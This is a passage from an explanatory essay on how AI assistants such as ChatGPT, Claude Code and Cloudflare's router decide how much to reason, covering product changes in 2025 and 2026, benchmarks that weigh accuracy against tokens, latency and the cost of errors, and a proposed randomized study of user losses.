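| August 2025 | GPT-5 with a router, followed by Auto, Fast and Thinking modes | The router, unless the user picks a mode |
| November 2025 | Light reasoning in GPT-5.1 Instant | The router and the model |
| December 2025 | End of automatic switching for free and Go users | The user on those plans, the router for Plus and Pro |
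| March 2026 | A menu of Instant, Thinking and Pro, with automatic switching under "Configure" | The user, or the router if switched on |
| August 2026 | A slider for Plus and Pro, and a Think button for free users | Mainly the user |
| October 2026 | GPT-6, with levels from Instant to Extra High | Mainly the user |

Even when users choose a thinking setting, the amount of thinking it provides can change without their input. When OpenAI shortened the Light and Standard thinking times of GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026, it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who wanted more thinking, by mistake. OpenAI took 25 days to restore it. Users who had selected Extended may not have known that they were getting less thinking than before.

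In 2025, a person who disliked a Thinking answer might have disliked the wait, the model's tone or both. The August 2026 update removed this source of confusion. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that it planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a single model now gives Plus and Pro users both instant and deeper answers, so more effort no longer feels like switching to a model with another style.

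Fast answers may also have improved enough to make the choice less important. OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default model for free users, was 62% less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant to give a response with at least one factual error. OpenAI doesn't give the error rates or say how much thinking Luna did in the test, so users can't work out how likely a fast answer is to contain an error.

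Free users now press the Think button when they want more reasoning. The button is easier to find than a model in a menu. But if they press it as rarely as they picked a reasoning model before the router, nearly all their questions will get a fast answer.

### Claude Code's lower default

Reducing thinking caused problems for Anthropic. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Users soon complained that the model used too many tokens and sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

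Anthropic tested medium effort and found what it called slightly lower intelligence, with much less delay on most tasks. Medium also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' limits last longer. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, with a notice at startup and an effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high. It has since set a higher default, xhigh, for Opus 4.7. The users it had heard from wanted more intelligence by default and preferred to turn the effort down themselves for simple tasks.

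Two other faults in Claude Code affected the quality of its work that spring.

| Change | Dates | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Reduced how much Claude thought |
| Bug in stored reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's break, kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning for the rest of the session |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 |

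The bug overlapped with the lower default for 12 days. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, which users could easily have blamed on low effort. It probably also used up people's limits faster, because the system had to process the conversation again at each step. The instruction to write less came after Anthropic had restored the old default, so it can't explain the complaints that led to that change. In a later test, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

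The lower default was the only one of these changes in effect for the 22 days before the bug appeared. Complaints from that period are therefore the best evidence that less thinking made Claude Code worse for some users, and Anthropic's tests had already pointed to a small loss. But Anthropic had told users it was lowering the effort, and people who know that a program is thinking less may notice mistakes they would once have overlooked, or blame the setting for mistakes the program would have made anyway.

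Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". It also mentions another explanation, that people had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws. That would normally happen gradually, so it fits a slow build-up of complaints better than a sudden rise after one update. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, so both explanations remain possible.

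Many users thought Anthropic was saving computing capacity for Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing. Axios reports that Anthropic denied this and pointed to a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, telling users they could change the setting at any time. Delay and usage limits are enough to explain the change, but a lower default would have saved capacity whatever the motive.

In programming, a small loss of quality can outweigh a large saving of time. Suppose medium effort saves a minute on each request but makes one request in fifty fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The programmer saves 50 minutes over fifty requests, so medium is worthwhile only if finding and fixing the extra mistake takes less time than that. Anthropic's test results could look favourable even if some programmers lost time overall, because a typical request was faster and nearly as good on medium.

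Many users kept the medium setting, and it isn't clear why. They may have been satisfied with it or ignored the notices. Some probably had no way of knowing whether high effort would have done better on their work. Most free ChatGPT users had also kept their default before the router was introduced.

### How Claude's thinking works in late 2026

Anthropic now describes the effort setting as soft guidance. According to its guide to steering Claude's thinking, each level sets how readily and how deeply the model thinks. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At medium, it may skip thinking on simple questions, and at high, it thinks on most requests that would benefit from it. At max, its thinking has no length limit.

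Medium is again a default, this time for developers who build on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The same label can stand for different amounts of thinking on different models, so this doesn't mean Anthropic has gone back to the policy that Claude Code's users rejected.

Developers can also steer how much Claude thinks with plain-language instructions, though the exact wording can matter. Anthropic advises them to set the effort level first and to add instructions only if Claude still thinks too much or too little. To reduce thinking, it suggests telling Claude to think only when this will meaningfully improve the answer and to respond directly when in doubt. To increase thinking, it suggests telling Claude that the task needs several steps of reasoning and that it should think carefully.

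Such an instruction makes a developer's product faster or more careful for all its users, who usually can't read the instruction. A tenant with $3,000 at risk who consults a property website's assistant needs Claude to think longer when in doubt, but won't know whether the developer has told it to answer directly instead.

Claude also tends to think less about each request as a conversation grows longer. Anthropic doesn't explain why. One harmless possibility is that the model can reuse what it worked out earlier. But a tenant might chat about neighbourhoods and removal firms for half an hour before asking for the date, and Claude would then tend to think less about that question than if it had come first.

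### A router that scores stakes

The router that Cloudflare announced on 30 September 2026 takes more account of how serious a mistake would be. Cloudflare runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, and its AI Gateway passes companies' requests to models from many providers. A classifier reads each request and chooses a model by weighing expected output quality against token price, according to Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). The classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026).

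In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and its success rate was ten percentage points lower. If Opus costs $1.50 per task, using the router for ten tasks saves $10 and causes one more failure on average. The saving is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than $10, about seven times the price of a task on Opus. The router would therefore suit a company that sorts support messages but not one that gives legal advice.

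Like most benchmarks, this one counts every failure the same, so it can't show whether scoring the stakes helps. A router that scores them well should allow more failures on trivial tasks to avoid failures on important ones. The tested router's ten extra failures per hundred tasks might all be on questions like the capital of France, or some might be on questions about leases. To find out, Cloudflare would have to weight each failure by the harm it does.

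According to InfoQ, practitioners have also questioned how accurate the stakes score remains during a long session with an agent. Suppose the tenant first says, "I'm about to give notice", and ten messages later asks, "So what was the date again?" The last message looks trivial by itself. The router would have to retain the high stakes score from the first message, or detect that the question depends on it.

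Cloudflare also offers its customers a view called Potential Savings. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the view uses the same signals as the router to find requests that a faster or cheaper model could probably have handled. As described, it doesn't identify requests where the model was too weak, which are the ones that would hurt the tenant.

Checking for urgency or stakes needn't add much delay. Cloudflare has released a model, Clef, that answers predefined questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. In one example, it estimates how likely it is that a customer's support request is urgent. The median response time is 209 milliseconds for the larger version and 39 milliseconds for the smaller one. A developer could use such a model to estimate how likely a user is to be in a hurry or to lose money from a mistake, then set the assistant's effort level accordingly. The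 published benchmarks cover tasks such as sorting banking queries, so the developer would first have to test whether the probabilities are accurate when judging stakes.

### Why the two groups seemed to want different things

Free ChatGPT users seemed to want speed, while programmers using Claude Code seemed to want more thought. Their different tasks are probably one reason, though the two cases differ in other ways too. A wrong answer to a casual question often does no harm, but a mistake in a program can take hours to find.

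| | ChatGPT's router for free users | Claude Code's default |
|---|---|---|
| What the company changed | More thinking on some requests | Less thinking on most requests |
| What thinking cost the user | Waiting time | Waiting time and part of a usage limit |
| How a user would notice | A long wait | A warning in the program, or code that failed |
| Evidence behind the reversal | A reported fall in daily use, and user feedback | Complaints |

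Claude Code's users asked for more reasoning even though it used up part of their allowance. Based on price alone, we would expect more demand from free users, who paid nothing for the extra reasoning.

What happened fits better with a difference in how easily users could spot mistakes. Programmers run their code, so they often find out when an answer was wrong. A person who asks ChatGPT for advice notices the wait immediately but may never discover a mistake. Some free users may therefore have preferred fast answers only because they couldn't see the mistakes in them. Habit may also have contributed. Free users had been getting quick replies for years before the router, while Claude Code's users had just spent several weeks with Opus 4.6 on high effort.

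The companies also relied on different kinds of evidence. Complaints come from people who care enough to write, whereas daily use also reflects those who leave without saying why. Most users kept medium effort, so Anthropic could have concluded that they were happy with it if it had gone by usage. If OpenAI had gone by complaints at the launch of GPT-5, it would have heard from paying customers who wanted more access to reasoning.

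Those customers were using ChatGPT too, so the difference may have more to do with how heavily people use an assistant and how much depends on its answers than with whether they are chatting or programming. A plan or a product is only a rough guide to either. A tenant who opens free ChatGPT once a month to ask about a lease looks like a casual user and gets the fast default, even though a wrong answer could cost two months' rent.

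## Measuring whether effort allocation serves users

OpenAI appears to have judged its router partly by how many people kept using ChatGPT, and Anthropic judged its lower default effort setting by complaints. Most of the other evidence is benchmark results, usually accuracy and token counts. None of this measures how much users lost through wrong answers and waiting.

### Equal accuracy, unequal service

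Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests. A wrong answer would cost the user $1 on 90 of them and $50 on the other 10. The table compares three assistants.

| Assistant | Errors on cheap requests | Errors on costly requests | Accuracy | Users' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 95% | $5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 95% | $54 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 90% | $10 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B's users lose almost eleven times as much. C is less accurate than B but serves its users much better. A and B could even use the same number of tokens, if A thought longer about the requests where mistakes do the most harm and B thought longer about others.

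Models with similar accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored answers from 21 open models, none of them reasoning models, on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (invented information stated confidently). In 85 of the 210 pairs, the two models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but reliably differed in how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased. That count relies on human ratings, and using model judges alone gave only 31 such pairs.

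The scale measures how wrong the text is, which may not match how much harm the error does. Wang gives a wrong publication date as an example of a minor error, but in the tenant's case a wrong date would cost $3,000.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the harm from wrong answers to 15,000 questions in *UtilityBench*. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into an estimate of how serious a wrong answer to each question would be. The score runs from 0 for the worst possible set of responses to 1 for the best. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but they scored 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748 respectively.

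Thinking made all four models tested more accurate on answerable questions, but not reliably more useful. MiMo V2.5's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 73.7%, while its usefulness score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. Half the questions in *UtilityBench* call for a refusal, and the model refused far fewer of them with thinking on, so the result reflects abstention as much as stakes. The benchmark assigns each question a single level of stakes, so it would count both tenants the same.

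### Accuracy, tokens and dollars

Some benchmarks combine accuracy and tokens into one number. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, use this formula, where accuracy is a percentage and *T* is the average number of output tokens:

score = accuracy − 10 × ln(T ÷ 10,000 + 1)

GPT-5.5 solves 86% of 200 problems at medium effort, using an average of 4,692 tokens, and 90% at xhigh, using 13,271. Medium has the higher score, 82.2 to 81.6, despite its lower accuracy.

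Whether medium is better depends on the user. At 50 tokens per second, xhigh takes about 172 seconds longer per problem and costs 26 cents more. If a second is worth one cent, the four extra points of accuracy are worthwhile when an error costs more than about $49. The formula ranks medium first for both the curious tenant and the one about to give notice, but xhigh is better for the second. Du and colleagues chose the formula's constants partly so that stronger models would rank above weaker ones, and did not base them on anything users said about waiting.

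Another weakness of dividing accuracy by tokens is that a low ratio can have several causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model may reason badly, reach its token limit before it answers, or write too much. The paper separates these causes by reporting how often the model finishes, how often its finished answers are right, and how long its responses are. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) counts only the accuracy that reasoning adds on the same test, which is closer to what an assistant needs to know. A model that scores 90% without thinking and 91% with it has a high accuracy per token in both modes, although thinking added only one percentage point.

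An average can also hide what Shim and colleagues call an efficiency tax, where a method saves tokens but becomes less accurate on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a compression method called LC-R1 reduced token use but lowered accuracy by ten points.

*Cost-of-Pass*, by Erol, El and colleagues (2025), converts tokens to money:

cost per correct answer = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that it is right

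This is what a user would pay on average to retry until an answer is right, provided the attempts are independent and the user can tell when an answer is right. A programmer with a good test can tell, but the tenant can't and will act on the first plausible date.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) instead adds up the dollar costs of tokens, waiting, and any error or abstention. The table applies both methods to the lease question, using the accuracy figures assumed earlier and valuing time at one cent a second.

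| | Fast answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of tokens | $0.045 | $0.195 |
| Wait | 2 s | 62 s |
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.06 | $0.21 |
| Expected total cost, curious tenant | $0.27 | $0.87 |
| Expected total cost, tenant giving notice | $600.07 | $150.82 |

By cost per correct answer, the fast answer is better for everyone. The total cost reverses that for the tenant with $3,000 at risk.

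Zellinger and Thomson's method requires a dollar cost for an error, which is hard to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, they multiply a malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333, though they also give the figure as $1,000. That is roughly what an error costs the doctor, and it leaves out most of the harm to patients because most misdiagnosed patients never sue. They define the "user" as the organization that deploys the model, and an assistant tuned to that organization's losses could think too little for the people it answers.

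### Answers that arrive too late

A price per second doesn't describe a hard deadline. If the last post goes in five minutes, a perfect date after six is worthless.

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that average answer quality and the share of answers that arrive in time aren't enough to measure how much users benefit, because a model may think longest on the cases where its answer matters most. Suppose answers improve the outcome by 0.2 on average and half arrive in time. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 0.1. But if on-time answers improve the outcome by only 0.05 and late ones would have improved it by 0.35, the user gets 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate.

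This pattern appeared in 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions, where Claude Haiku 5.5 had 2.1 seconds to accept or reject a sample. If it answered late, the system rejected the sample. Thinking mode's late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time. Based on the two separate figures, thinking mode should have delivered about as much value as fast mode, but it delivered less than half as much. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that the separate figures overestimate thinking mode's value, but it did not confirm that fast mode was better.

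An evaluation should therefore score whatever answer the user has when time runs out, and it should run under realistic traffic. On a single graphics processor, Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The server's total output tripled, but the share of thinking answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

### Distance from a perfect choice

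Researchers often compare a router with an oracle allocation, which picks a successful run after seeing all the results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods for choosing among 33 models and found that several, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Score |
|---|---|
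| At random | 48.8 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, known afterwards | 73.1 |
| Any model that got the question right, known afterwards | 91.6 |

The best router achieved most of the gain available from knowing what kind of question it had (the second-to-last row), but little of the gain from knowing which model would succeed on that particular question (the last row).

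Some of that second gain is luck, as it was for effort settings, so no router could achieve it.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) estimates the size of this effect from 30 responses per question by each of 11 open models. If the models' errors are independent, the oracle beats the best possible single choice by 0.4 points on grade-school mathematics, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on graduate-level science. The models ran with little randomness, so the effect may be larger when there is more.

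*The Capability Frontier* (2026) identifies a related bias, the optimizer's curse, in which whichever option looks best in a few noisy runs has probably been lucky. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the best effort level from one set of runs and measuring its success in another.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 21 routing methods reached similar accuracy, well below the oracle's, and that more training data and larger networks helped only modestly. The paper suggests that routers need evidence from a first attempt, such as part of an answer. But even a router that matched the oracle could serve users badly, because the oracle counts every success equally.

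### Scoring too much and too little thinking together

A model can pass a test for overthinking by never thinking, so *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also tests for underthinking. The overthinking test has 1,460 easy questions, such as how long a one-metre rod is in centimetres. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers kept those that a model answered correctly eight times out of eight. The underthinking test has 610 puzzles and competition problems, mostly of kinds where a small thinking model had beaten a much larger non-thinking one by more than ten points.

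On the easy test, a right answer after *n* thinking tokens scores 1 − n/1,000, or zero if *n* exceeds 1,000. On the hard test, only accuracy counts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays low if either one is low:

score = 2 × easy × hard ÷ (easy + hard)

OpenAI's o3 did best of 33 models, scoring 78.6 on the easy test, 65.0 on the hard one and 71.1 overall. Qwen3 models averaged 24.3 when they always thought and 23.7 when they never did. A router trained to choose when they should think raised the average to 46.9, compared with 61.2 when they thought on every hard-test question and no easy-test ones. These models are now old, but both tests are still needed, because methods for shortening reasoning lowered accuracy on the hard test in five of six trials.

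The benchmark also exposed some poor reasons for thinking longer. Each irrelevant option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 thinking tokens, and questions with numerical answers got more thought even when they were simple.

However, the construction leaves out the cases that matter most to the tenant. Every question comes from a set where one mode is usually right, so a model can do well by recognizing which set a question came from. The lease question is harder than it looks, and the filter for easy questions would tend to remove it. The penalty for thinking longer is also severe. At 50 tokens per second, a right answer on the easy test scores nothing after 20 seconds, whereas even the curious tenant would wait up to 100 seconds to avoid a one-dollar error.

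*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) extends the idea to agents by grading their work for over-reasoning and under-reasoning against a written rubric. Cases graded as over-reasoning took longer and used more tools without proportionately better results, and cases graded as under-reasoning had wrong or incomplete answers. The second finding may be partly circular, since a grader who sees a wrong answer can easily conclude that the agent should have thought more.

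Overthinking can waste tokens or lower accuracy, and the two don't always go together. In tests by Guan and colleagues, 78.8% of the tokens spent on mathematics problems from the MATH set came after the point of highest accuracy. This was the largest share of any question set, but these problems had the smallest loss of accuracy. Graduate-level science questions had a smaller share, 61.4%, and the largest loss. A patient user would care only about the lost accuracy, while a user in a hurry would care about both.

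### What users' behaviour can and can't show

Companies can observe how people react to their products without needing an answer key, but each reaction has several possible causes.

| Measure | What it seems to show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use falls | The answers got worse | People dislike the wait, or another feature changed |
| Ratings rise | More thinking improved the answers | The wait made the same answers seem more thoughtful |
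| Users switch to a faster mode | They don't need the extra accuracy | They dislike the slower model's style, or are saving a limited allowance |
| Few users retry | The answers were right | The wrong answers looked plausible |
| Users abandon requests | The wait was too long | They found the answer elsewhere, or left the task running |

These measures favour speed, since users notice waits more easily than errors. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about a lease. With fast answers, 200 get a wrong date and 20 of them notice. With a minute of thinking, 50 give up waiting, about 48 of the rest get a wrong date, and 5 of those notice. Thinking reduces the number of tenants who believe a wrong date from 180 to 43, but it looks worse to the company, which sees 55 failures instead of 20.

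A company can get better evidence without changing what users see. tianpan.co's *Quality-Aware Model Routing* (2026), a blog post for developers, recommends sending 5% to 10% of real requests to several models at once, showing the user only one response and comparing the rest privately. A company could do the same with one model at several effort settings. The comparison would show how more thinking would have changed the answer, but not how much a wrong answer harmed the user.

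### Tasks with no answer key

Critics say that routers give too little effort to writing, advice and other work that a program can't grade. This is plausible because experiments such as those of Kim and colleagues train models on mathematics. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing routers, scores quality mainly by matching reference answers, checking mathematics and running code, with judging by a language model as an option. A router developed this way has little chance to learn that a condolence letter might benefit from more thought. Without scores for such work, critics also can't easily show how often more thought would improve it.

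One way to measure this is to have a judge compare low-effort and high-effort versions of the same letter without knowing which is which. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* does something similar for routers. It uses a judge model from a different provider and shows each pair in both orders, since judges may favour whichever answer comes first. Both texts should also appear at the same speed, or judges may prefer one because it took longer.

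People are more reliable judges than models, at least of severity. In Wang's study, the average rating from three people had a reliability of 0.85 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.55 for the average from two model judges. The person who asked for a personal letter is probably the best judge of it.

To judge whether longer thinking was worthwhile, researchers need to ask people which answer they prefer and how long they would have waited for it. Suppose people prefer the high-effort letter 65% of the time, but most say they would have waited only 20 seconds for it. If it took 40 seconds, a fast draft was the better choice.

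Reviewers can also check parts of such tasks. Before seeing any output, the user could list what a good response must respect, for example that the dead man wasn't religious, or that the letter mustn't mention the accident. Reviewers can then count how many of those points each version misses. For advice, they can ask the user weeks later whether they followed it and what happened, although a good outcome may be due more to luck than to the advice.

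### A direct test

A better evaluation would randomly assign people to different ways of choosing effort and measure what they lose. Everyone would use the same model at the same price for several weeks. There would be four groups:

- **Automatic:** the assistant chooses the effort for each request.
- **Manual:** the user chooses from a menu.
- **Informed:** the assistant chooses after reading the user's own statement of deadline and stakes.
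- **Fixed:** every request gets medium effort.

Before sending a request, users would state when they need the answer, what a mistake would cost, and how many minutes they would give up to avoid it. The assistant would see these answers only in the informed group. The questions might change behaviour, since someone who has just typed "$3,000" as the cost of a mistake is more likely to select high effort. Omitting the questions for a random part of each group would show how large this effect is.

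The researchers would rerun each request in the background, four times at each of low, medium and high effort. The repeats would help separate a good choice of effort from a lucky answer, which Sun and colleagues couldn't do with single runs on agent tasks. Requests that send emails or make payments would have to run in a simulated copy.

Experts who don't know which group an answer came from would check a random sample of answers, whether or not the user complained, and every answer to a high-stakes request. The researchers would also contact users after a week and again after three months, by which time a landlord, for example, may have replied. If an expert finds a dangerous error, the researchers should tell the user at once and record the loss the error would probably have caused.

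The main result would be the average loss per request:

loss = harm from an error or a missed deadline + seconds waited × price of time + price of tokens

Rare, serious errors would dominate this average, so the study must be large. Suppose one arrangement makes errors on 10% of high-stakes requests and another on 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 430 high-stakes requests per group, or 4,300 requests per group if one in ten is high-stakes. It would need more if some requests came from the same person, because they provide less information than the same number from different people. At 4,300 requests per group, rerunning each request 12 times at an average of 12 cents per run would cost about $25,000 for all four groups, and expert checking would probably cost more.

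The researchers should settle the analysis in advance, as Barazandeh and colleagues did, including how they will group the users. They could usefully group them by how often they use an assistant, whether they can test its answers, and how much they typically have at stake. If the researchers tried many groupings after seeing the results, they would almost certainly find some group that seems to prefer each arrangement.

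| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The automatic group loses least and makes no more costly errors than the manual group | Letting the assistant choose |
| The manual group loses least, and its users select more effort when more is at stake | Letting the user choose |
| The automatic group loses less on ordinary requests, the manual group on costly ones | An automatic default with a prominent override |
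| The informed group loses much less than the automatic group | Asking about deadlines and stakes when they are unclear |
| No group loses less than the fixed group | One default for everyone |

The best way to set thinking time could differ between groups of users. Programmers who run their code might do best choosing it from a menu, while people who ask about a lease once a year might be better off letting the assistant decide. A company could then offer each group a different default.

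The reruns would help explain a poor result for automatic choice. If the assistant often skipped thinking on questions where the reruns show that thinking greatly improves accuracy, it misjudged the problem and needs better training. If it judged the gain well but gave a question with $3,000 at stake no more thought than one with a dollar at stake, it needs to learn more about the user.
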